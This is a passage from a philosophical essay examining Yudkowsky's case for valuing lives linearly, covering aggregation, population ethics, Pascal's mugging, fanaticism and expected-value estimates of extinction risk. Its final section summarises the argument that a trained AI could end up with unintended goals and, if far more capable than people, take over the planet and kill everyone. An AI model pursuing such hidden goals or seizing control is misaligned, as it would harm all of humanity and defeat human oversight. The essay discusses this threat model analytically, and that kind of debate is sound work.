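Yudkowsky therefore also needs a moral argument for linear value, and he gives one in *The "Intuitions" Behind "Utilitarianism"*, another post from the same month. He argues that whether to save one life here doesn't depend on how many people already exist on the other side of the planet: "3 = 1 + 1 + 1, no matter what other quantities you add".

The arithmetic is not in dispute, and the moral premise, that a life doesn't lose value when other people are safe, is hard to deny. With the logarithmic function, the first rescue adds 0.69 and the 401st adds 0.0025, about 280 times less, although the 401st person has just as much to lose. The function also has to start from zero for each rescuer. If it counted everyone alive, more than six billion people at the time, the curve would be almost straight over a few hundred lives, and the gamble would have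 the higher expected value. So saving 400 people for certain is the better choice only if value depends on how many people the rescuer has personally saved, which looks more like concern for the warm glow than for the patients.

The logarithmic function, unlike a linear one, also makes a person's answer depend on whether they consider repeated choices one by one or together. If the choice comes up a hundred times, someone who always plays safe saves 40,000 people. Someone who always gambles saves 45,000 on average and, if the gambles are independent, has about a 99.8% chance of saving more than 40,000. Even a person with the logarithmic function should then gamble every time if they look at the total, though they would play safe if they considered each choice alone.

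Each patient also has reason to want the gamble if the first option saves 400 of the 500 at random, because their chance of survival is 80% under that option and 90% under the gamble. Carlsmith uses a more extreme version, in which 1,000 people are drowning and a rescuer can either save one at random for certain or take a 1% chance of saving them all. Each person is ten times as likely to live under the second plan, and Carlsmith asks why anyone who refuses it would call what they are doing "helping people".

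This argument is weaker if everyone knows in advance which 400 the first option would save. The gamble would lower those people's chance of survival from 100% to 90%, and they would outvote the other 100. The gamble still has the larger total gain, because 100 people gain 90 percentage points each and 400 lose 10 each. But the argument was supposed to justify adding gains and losses across people, so it can't assume that we may do so. Carlsmith thinks that knowing the names shouldn't matter, partly because if it did, everyone should pay to stop the rescuer from learning them.

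He has another argument that doesn't need a vote, and it adapts easily to the 500. Suppose one ball is drawn from an urn of ten. The gamble saves all 500 people on balls 1 to 9 and nobody on ball 10. For each of the first nine balls, we choose a different group of 50 people to save on ball 10 instead of on that ball. Everyone still has a nine in ten chance of being saved, but every ball now saves 450 people. If the swaps don't change how good the plan is, the original gamble is as good as saving 450 people for certain.

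Someone with the logarithmic function has to say that the swaps improved things, although nobody's chances changed. A person could hold that view if, for instance, they care whether a village survives at all, but then they value something besides the villagers' individual lives.

### Gowder on duties and small harms

Paul Gowder, a lawyer and political philosopher, had objected in a comment on the 2007 post to giving lives comparable values. Yudkowsky replied that he came from a background in artificial intelligence, so he naturally wondered how anyone would compute a duty except as a contribution to expected utility. He also asked whether, if saving life had absolute priority over everything else, the tiniest chance of saving one person would justify making a billion people very unhappy for fifty years.

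Gowder answered that many philosophers who believe in duties don't expect a procedure that settles every case. The plausible principles leave hard cases open, and some duties let a person choose when to act on them. This is a fair answer to the demand for a formula, but it doesn't help a rescuer choose between a small chance of saving many people and a large chance of saving one.

Yudkowsky has the stronger case on whether lives take absolute priority. In the 2008 post he argues that if lives always came first, nothing else would ever affect a decision, because almost any act changes somebody's risk of death a little. People who say that no sum of money is worth a life will still drive an extra mile to save $10. One remedy is to ignore risks below some threshold, but Barrington (2022), in *Deontological decision theory*, shows that an agent who ignores a possible state of the world can't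 distinguish between a bad outcome and a much worse one in that state, and will refuse any bet on it. Giving up absolute priority doesn't establish linear value, however, and a person could also rank lives above money and multiply when comparing lives with lives.

The most disputed case involves small harms. *Feeling Moral* compares sparing one person a slow death by shark attack with sparing a googolplex of people a hiccup each. A googolplex is 1 followed by a googol of zeros, and a googol is 1 followed by a hundred zeros. Yudkowsky says that anyone who gives a hiccup any negative value must, "on pain of decision-theoretic incoherence", accept that enough hiccups are worse than the attack. This claim is too strong. Suppose *n* hiccups have a badness of *n*/(*n* + 1) and the shark attack has a badness of 10. Each hiccup then makes things worse, but the total never reaches 1, so one can coherently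 hold that no number of hiccups is worse than the attack. Yudkowsky again needs the premise that every additional harm counts the same.

Gowder rejected that premise for the version in the original blog post, which compared dust specks in a googolplex of eyes with fifty years of torture. In later comments (LessWrong, *All of Paul_Gowder's Comments + Replies*), he wrote that specks spread over different people could never add up to torture. He compared slapping a hundred people once with slapping one person a hundred times: "The first is a series of slaps. The second is a beating." Yet he also thought that some number of forced nipple piercings would be as bad as the torture, and wondered why his intuition differed there. He thought money pumps were contrived because they never happen in real life. He believed he owed Yudkowsky a further reply.

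Many philosophers distrust intuitions like Gowder's because nobody can grasp such large numbers. In *Intuitions about large number cases*, Pummer argues that the intuition has some support that doesn't depend on grasping the numbers. Others accept limited aggregation, which lets us add up claims only when they are close enough in strength to the claims on the other side. On this view, five lives can outweigh one life, but no number of hiccups can. Horton has argued that every such view faces a "fatal dilemma". On one side of the dilemma, a group with the winning claims could lose after more people with claims at least as strong join it. *Limited Aggregation's Non-Fatal Non-Dilemma* disputes this, but the disagreement doesn't affect rescues in which everyone stands to lose their life.

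### Multiply or divide

The cryptographer Wei Dai questioned why feelings need correcting at all. In "Boredom vs. Scope Insensitivity" (2009), Dai compared saving a hundred strangers with watching a film a hundred times. In both cases, pleasure grows more slowly than the number, yet nobody tells a bored viewer to "shut up and multiply". Dai suspected that scope insensitivity, which starts with numbers as low as two, is an adaptation rather than an arithmetic error. Any argument for valuing lives linearly would have to not work equally well for films, which rules out the argument that saving a life feels good.

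The argument from the patients' chances passes this test. A film is worth watching for what the viewer gets out of it, but a stranger has a life to lose whether or not the rescuer feels anything.

Dai's second challenge is harder. Yudkowsky started with his concern for one person and multiplied it by the population. In "Shut Up and Divide?", Dai described noticing how limited his concern for humanity was and deciding that it made no sense to care much about random individuals. Respondents to the bird survey offered an average of $80 to save 2,000 birds and $88 to save 200,000. Multiplying the first figure gives $8,000 for 200,000 birds, while dividing the second gives 88 cents for 2,000. Both methods are linear, so consistency is no reason to prefer either.

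One commenter, in a reply to Dai on the Effective Altruism Forum, broke the tie by looking at second-order desires. The commenter often didn't want to help strangers but did "want to want to", and found no matching wish to care less. This gives people who share that wish a reason to care more. Someone who doesn't share it can agree that ten lives are worth ten times as much as one and still give very little to save one or ten.

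### Killing one person to save two

Some readers took linear value to mean that a surgeon should cut up a healthy taxi driver if her organs would save six patients. One reply on LessWrong was that most utilitarians would refuse, because bad things happen when people can't trust doctors. Yudkowsky gave a broader answer in "Ends Don't Justify Means (Among Humans)" in October 2008. He argued that evolution has made people prone to seize power and harm others while sincerely believing they are serving the common good. A person who concludes that a murder would save five lives should therefore suspect the reasoning, and he thought a flat rule against such acts works better than case-by-case calculation. He accepted that killing one to save five would be right for artificial minds that were not prone to corruption by power and knew the facts for certain.

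This limit is based on human unreliability and doesn't change how lives are counted. Anyone who thinks that killing is wrong in itself, as most of the rabbis did, needs a different limit, and the argument from each person's chances challenges it. *The Best Argument Against Deontology Is About Suitcases*, a blog post about a paper by Kacper Kowalczyk, describes three people, each shut in a suitcase. Two are on a railway track in front of a train and one is on a footbridge above it, and nobody knows who is where. Pushing the suitcase off the bridge would stop the train. Each person has a one-in-three chance of dying if you push and a two-in-three chance if you don't, so all three have reason to want you to push. A defender of the ban on killing can say that wanting a better chance isn't the same as consenting to be the one who falls. But if the patients' interests settle the choice between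 400 and 500, the defender has to explain why the interests of the people in the suitcases don't settle this one.

Yudkowsky's comparison of the wasteful rescuer with a murderer goes further than any of these arguments. A murderer's victim would have lived if the murderer had done nothing, but the patients the philanthropist passes over would have died anyway. If he had bought a yacht instead, up to a hundred more would have died with them. A reader commenting on the 2007 post asked whether people in rich countries who could save lives by giving up luxuries were all murderers too. The reply was that they were, only without the social condemnation.

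The line between killing and failing to save is blurred in places. Suppose your financial adviser wrongly believes that you want to pay for a stranger's treatment, and you phone to stop him on his way to donate. It is hard to say whether you have killed the stranger or let him die. But linear value is a claim about how bad the deaths are, and two deaths can be twice as bad as one without making the person who failed to prevent them a killer.

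## Calculations about human extinction

Yudkowsky refers twice in "One Life Against the World" to lives beyond those of the people alive in 2007. He adds in brackets "never mind the expected value of posterity", meaning everyone who could still be born if humanity survives. Later he writes that whoever saves the actual world has as good as saved "an intergalactic civilization". He gives no number for either, and doesn't need one for his argument, since six billion lives are plainly more than one.

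A year later, Yudkowsky (2008) addressed human extinction directly in *Cognitive biases potentially affecting judgement of global risks*. He argued that the brain cannot produce an emotion a thousand times as strong as the grief of one funeral, and that raising a threatened death toll from 10 million to 100 million only "adds one more zero on paper for our eyes to glaze over".

Yudkowsky suspected that people seem to switch to a different way of thinking when a death toll far exceeds the roughly 60 million killed in the Second World War. They would be outraged by a proposal to wipe out Britain, yet they discuss human extinction calmly, as if it belonged to novels and prophecy. Some even say that perhaps the species doesn't deserve to survive. Yudkowsky admitted that his evidence was anecdotal and called for experiments. He also wrote that the stakes include both the six billion people then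 alive and all the stars that their descendants may one day reach.

### Eight thousand lives or ten billion

Suppose a project cuts the risk of human extinction by one in a million. If we count only the roughly 8 billion people now alive, the project saves an expected 8,000 lives (8,000,000,000 × 0.000001).

If future people count too, the answer depends on how many there could be. The philosopher Nick Bostrom gave a deliberately low figure in "Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority" (2013). He assumed that Earth stays habitable for a billion years and supports a billion people at a time. If each lives for a century, that makes 10¹⁶ lives, and the project saves 10 billion of them.

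Bostrom first made this kind of calculation in "Astronomical Waste" (2003), with much larger numbers. He estimated that every century of delay in settling the nearby galaxies prevents about 10³⁸ potential lives, most of them simulated on computers. Even so, he concluded that utilitarians should worry more about extinction than about delay, because a civilisation that starts late loses only a small part of its future.

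Counting future people makes the project 1.25 million times as valuable, but nothing in the story of the man with the Pepsi supports that increase. Both children on the track exist and will lose their lives if nobody helps, which isn't true of people who are never born. Getting from 8,000 lives to 10 billion requires the further premise that creating a life is as good as saving one. Even if a new life is worth only a thousandth of a saved one, the project is worth 10 million saved lives. But that figure still assumes that every new life adds the same amount, up to the last of the 10¹⁶.

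Hanson had asserted the full premise in his comment on the 2007 post, when he equated creating a life with saving someone who has a whole lifetime ahead. Yudkowsky didn't accept it, replying that the universe appears to be so large that everyone who could exist already does somewhere. If so, nobody can add a person to the total, only make it more common for people's lives to go well. He argued that the average standard of living is what matters in such a universe, and he did not favour creating lots of people if that would lower it.

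Hanson answered that if every possible person exists, so does every possible history of every person, which seems to leave no frequencies to change. Yudkowsky conceded that this was one of the rare issues that still confused him. He pointed out that loaded dice do come up unevenly, so perhaps we can still shift the odds towards good lives. So in 2007, the same year he mentioned posterity, he doubted the premise needed to get from 8,000 lives to 10 billion.

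He was closer to it in January 2014, when he debated the question with Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell. In the transcript, *conversation between Luke Muehlhauser, Eliezer Yudkowsky, and Holden Karnofsky, about existential risk* (Muehlhauser, Yudkowsky and Karnofsky, 2014), Yudkowsky says that creating a life is worth less than saving one, but not ten times less. On that view, the project is worth more than a billion saved lives. But he still often suspected that he cared about the average quality of life across the whole multiverse, in which case adding people here would be good only if their lives were better than average.

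Karnofsky compared the world to a beautiful painting with dirt on it, the dirt being present suffering. He very much wanted the dirt cleaned off. Making the painting bigger might also be good, but he suspected that the value of extra size would level off at some point. An enormous happy civilisation might be only three times as valuable as a happy one of seven billion. Yudkowsky asked him to imagine a common chemical that causes painless heart attacks. Removing it would lengthen people's lives, which also makes the painting bigger. Karnofsky said he would probably want the chemical gone, but was less sure about lives a hundred times as long. He added that thought experiments this exotic rarely changed his mind.

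Valuing each additional life less is easier to defend for future people than for the 500 patients, who all existed and had equally much to lose. People who are never born don't exist to lose anything. Yudkowsky's answer was to imagine being one of those future people and ask whether you would rather never have existed, but this assumes that the person already exists.

Karnofsky later wrote out the case for the premise himself in *Debating myself on whether “extra lives lived” are as good*, where he argues with a utilitarian version of himself. The utilitarian argues that if new happy lives are neutral and new miserable ones are bad, every birth is bad on balance, because it carries some risk of a miserable life. Extinction would then be welcome, and anyone who finds that absurd has to give new happy lives some value.

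This is a good argument against giving them none, but it doesn't show that their value adds up without limit. The non-utilitarian Karnofsky objects that if it did, enough barely worthwhile lives would make up for 10¹⁸ people suffering horribly. With $1 billion to give away, Karnofsky would spend a chunk of it, though probably less than half, on existential risk because of these arguments. He thinks the danger from AI is large and neglected enough to be worth working on even without these arguments.

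### Surveys about extinction

In 1984 Derek Parfit asked readers to compare peace, a nuclear war that kills 99% of humanity and a war that kills everyone. He thought most people would see the biggest difference between peace and the 99% war, but he believed the difference between the two wars was greater. In *Effective altruism, risk, and human extinction*, Pettigrew (2022) calculates that a war that cuts the population from 8 billion to 80 million, followed by a recovery within a thousand years, would destroy just under 8,000 billion years of life. Total extinction would destroy more than a million times as much, assuming that humanity would otherwise have survived for another billion years with a steady population of 10 billion.

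Stefan Schubert, Lucius Caviola and Nadira Faber tested Parfit's guess in 2019, with 2,507 people from the British and American public and British universities. Of the Americans they asked, 78% agreed that humanity should prevent its own extinction. In the main experiment, people compared no catastrophe, one that kills 80% of humanity and one that kills 100%. Only 23% thought that going from 80% to 100% was worse than going from no catastrophe to 80%. This rose to 44% when the victims were zebras, and to 47% when the catastrophe sterilised people instead of killing them. It was 50% when people were reminded to consider the long-term consequences, and 77% when they were told that survival would lead to a future better than today's in every way.

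The smaller catastrophe kills 80% of the people alive, and going from there to extinction kills the other 20%, so anyone who counts only the living should judge the first step worse. The majority's answer therefore isn't necessarily a failure to multiply. People seem to have counted deaths until something drew their attention to the future. The results also give little support to Yudkowsky's impression that people stop minding when the number of deaths is large enough.

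The results of a follow-up by Matthew Coleman, Caviola and colleagues, with 2,541 people in the United States and China, look more like scope insensitivity. The median American put the chance of extinction this century at 5%, but thought the chance would have to be around 30% for preventing extinction to be the top priority. At today's population, a 5% chance of extinction means 400 million expected deaths.

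### Pascal's mugger

If future lives count in full, even a tiny reduction in the risk of extinction can look better than an ordinary rescue. In Pettigrew's example, a donation to a malaria charity has a 90% chance of saving ten children, who would each live another 70 years. The expected gain is 630 years of life. The same donation to a fund against extinction would almost certainly achieve nothing, but it might lower the risk by one in a million billion, an expected gain of about 9,000 years.

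Three months before he told his readers to shut up and multiply, Yudkowsky had found a case where he would not follow such a calculation. In *Pascal's Mugging* (2007), a stranger demands five dollars and threatens to use magic powers from outside our universe to kill 3↑↑↑↑3 people unless he gets it. The arrows are a notation for very large numbers. 3↑↑3 is 3²⁷, or 7,625,597,484,987, and 3↑↑↑3 is a tower of exponents containing that many threes. The mugger's number has one more arrow and is vastly larger.

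The mugger is almost certainly lying, but the calculation depends on how unlikely his story is. On a standard formal account of Occam's razor, the probability of a hypothesis halves with each extra bit needed to describe it. Four arrows and two threes take very few bits to describe, so the number of victims can grow far faster than the probability shrinks. The expected number of deaths is then enormous, and paying looks like a bargain. Yudkowsky wrote that he would sooner question his grasp of rationality than hand over the money, but he couldn't say which step was wrong. He worried that an AI built to act on such calculations would pay.

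Hanson suggested that a story about *N* victims is less likely to be true the larger *N* is, since very few people can decide the fate of so many others. If the chance is at most 1 in *N*, the expected number of deaths is at most one. But the same reasoning would reduce the expected value of trying to prevent extinction, because anyone who can prevent it now would be in an extremely unusual position.

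Some readers thought that Yudkowsky's concern about AI was itself a Pascal's mugging. By 2013 he was telling people not to multiply tiny probabilities by large impacts when choosing which existential risks to work on. He argued that if one project has only a tiny chance of affecting the fate of the world, another should have a better chance of an equally large effect. *Being Half-Rational About Pascal's Wager Is Even Worse* also warns against the opposite mistake of making any danger look negligible by breaking it into a long chain of conditions and multiplying their probabilities.

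He made an exception for small contributions to a large effort. Suppose ten million equal donations would together cut the risk of extinction by ten percentage points. Each would cut it by one in a hundred million on average, saving 80 expected lives among people already alive. An effect that small is no more suspicious than the effect of one vote in an election. The case for donating would be a Pascal's mugging only if the whole effort had a tiny chance of working.

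Yudkowsky told Karnofsky in 2014 that the problem of small risks didn't bother him much, because he put the danger from AI above 50%. But people can't always prevent a likely disaster. In April 2022 he wrote as if survival were nearly impossible, and someone that pessimistic might think any effort has little chance of success. Still, a one in a thousand chance of saving 8 billion people amounts to 8 million expected lives saved, and people can take that seriously without relying on the mugger's numbers.

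### Following expected value to the end

Philosophers call it fanaticism to prefer a tiny chance of something vast to a modest good that is certain. In "A Paradox for Tiny Probabilities and Enormous Values", Nick Beckstead and Teruji Thomas show how hard fanaticism is to avoid. In their example, you are dying and have a ticket for one more happy year. Someone offers to swap it for a 99.9% chance of ten years. Each further swap multiplies the years by ten and cuts the chance by another 0.1%. Each swap looks sensible, but after 50,000 of them you have about two chances in 10²² of living another day. You can accept this result, or refuse some swap and give up an enormous gain to avoid a tiny extra risk. The only other option is to deny that if A is better than B and B is better than C, A must be better than C.

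Wilkinson (2020), in *In Defense of Fanaticism*, accepts the result because he thinks the alternatives are worse. One is that decisions would depend on remote events that nobody can affect, including those in ancient Egypt. Karnofsky's painting illustrates this. If the value of extra lives flattens out, the value of the next life depends on how many people have already lived, and a charity might need to know how many people lived in ancient Egypt before choosing what to fund. This is a real problem for flattening, but Wilkinson's conclusion also has a problem, because a fanatic has no obvious reason to refuse the mugger.

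Pettigrew thinks that expected utility is the wrong rule, and that a more cautious one could recommend the end of humanity. He compares a Happy Future Fund with a Quiet End Foundation, which works towards a painless extinction. A donation to the fund lowers the chance of early extinction by 6ε, where ε is a tiny probability. It raises the chance of a long happy future by 3ε, of a middling one by 2ε, and of a long miserable one by ε. In the miserable future, for instance, a small oligarchy enslaves everyone else.

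Some invented figures illustrate the reversal. Suppose the happy future is worth 1, the middling one 0.1, extinction 0 and misery −1. The donation then raises expected value by 3ε + 0.2ε − ε = 2.2ε. Pettigrew instead uses the philosopher Lara Buchak's theory, which lets people give more weight to worse outcomes. One version starts from the value of the worst outcome and adds each improvement, multiplied by the square of the probability of doing at least that well. Suppose the chances are 10% for the happy future, 40% for the middling one, 49% for extinction and 1% for misery. The extra risk of misery now lowers the donation's value by 1.98ε, while the better prospects raise it by only 1.04ε. On this theory, the donor should keep the money or, better still, give it to the Quiet End Foundation.

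With these figures, the fund is again the better choice if it adds about half as much to the chance of misery, so the result depends on a quantity that nobody knows. Pettigrew finds the conclusion troubling and looks for ways to resist it. In a 2019 lecture, Buchak applied her own theory and reached a milder conclusion, that averting extinction should take priority over improving people's health today, but improving their health should take priority over making a wonderful distant future more likely.

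The philosopher David Thorstad criticizes the arithmetic in *Mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk*. He points out that Bostrom's 10¹⁶ lives require humanity to survive for a billion years, or ten million centuries, and that preventing one disaster now doesn't prevent later ones. To have even a one in 100 million chance of lasting that long at a constant level of risk, humanity would have to keep the risk of extinction down to about 1.8 in a million per century.

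Suppose instead that each century has 10 billion lives in it and a 20% risk of extinction. Humanity can then expect about four more centuries if it survives this one. Cutting this century's risk by one in a million saves 50 billion × 0.000001 = 50,000 expected lives, about six times the figure for people now alive but far below Bostrom's 10 billion. Reaching Bostrom's figure requires the risk to fall almost to zero soon and stay there. Yudkowsky has a reason to think it could, since he expects that a superintelligence with humane values could guard against later dangers. But that is a prediction about technology, which the calculation can't establish.

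### Yudkowsky on AI

In September 2025 Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, the president of his institute, published the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They argue that companies grow an AI by training it rather than designing its goals, and that training doesn't ensure the AI will have the goals the companies intended. In their view, an AI far more capable than people and with different goals would use the planet for its own purposes, and everyone would die. Because nobody would get a second try, they want an international agreement to stop anyone from building such a system with present methods.

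This argument applies even if we count only people alive now. A treaty that lowered the chance of everyone dying by one percentage point would save 80 million expected lives among them. The argument also doesn't rely on tiny probabilities, but it depends on the claims about how AI behaves, and many forecasters think disaster is much less likely. In a 2022 Forecasting Research Institute tournament, the median superforecaster, someone with an excellent record of predicting world events, put the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 at 0.38%, and the median AI expert put it at 3%.

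Those superforecasters underestimated the pace of AI progress. They gave AI a 2.3% chance of reaching gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and it did so in July 2025. This doesn't show that they were wrong about extinction, which also depends on what capable systems do. But at today's population, even a 0.38% chance of extinction means about 30 million expected deaths, enough to justify a lot of work on prevention.

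Future lives matter more to the question of how long to delay superintelligence. About 60 million people die every year, and a safe superintelligence might prevent many of those deaths. If it could prevent all of them, a year's delay would mean the deaths of 0.75% of the people now alive. If only present lives count, the delay would have to reduce the risk of extinction by at least 0.75 percentage points to be justified. If 10¹⁶ future lives count too, a far smaller reduction would be enough. In "Astronomical Waste", Bostrom calculated that a one-point reduction in existential risk would be worth a delay of more than 10 million years.
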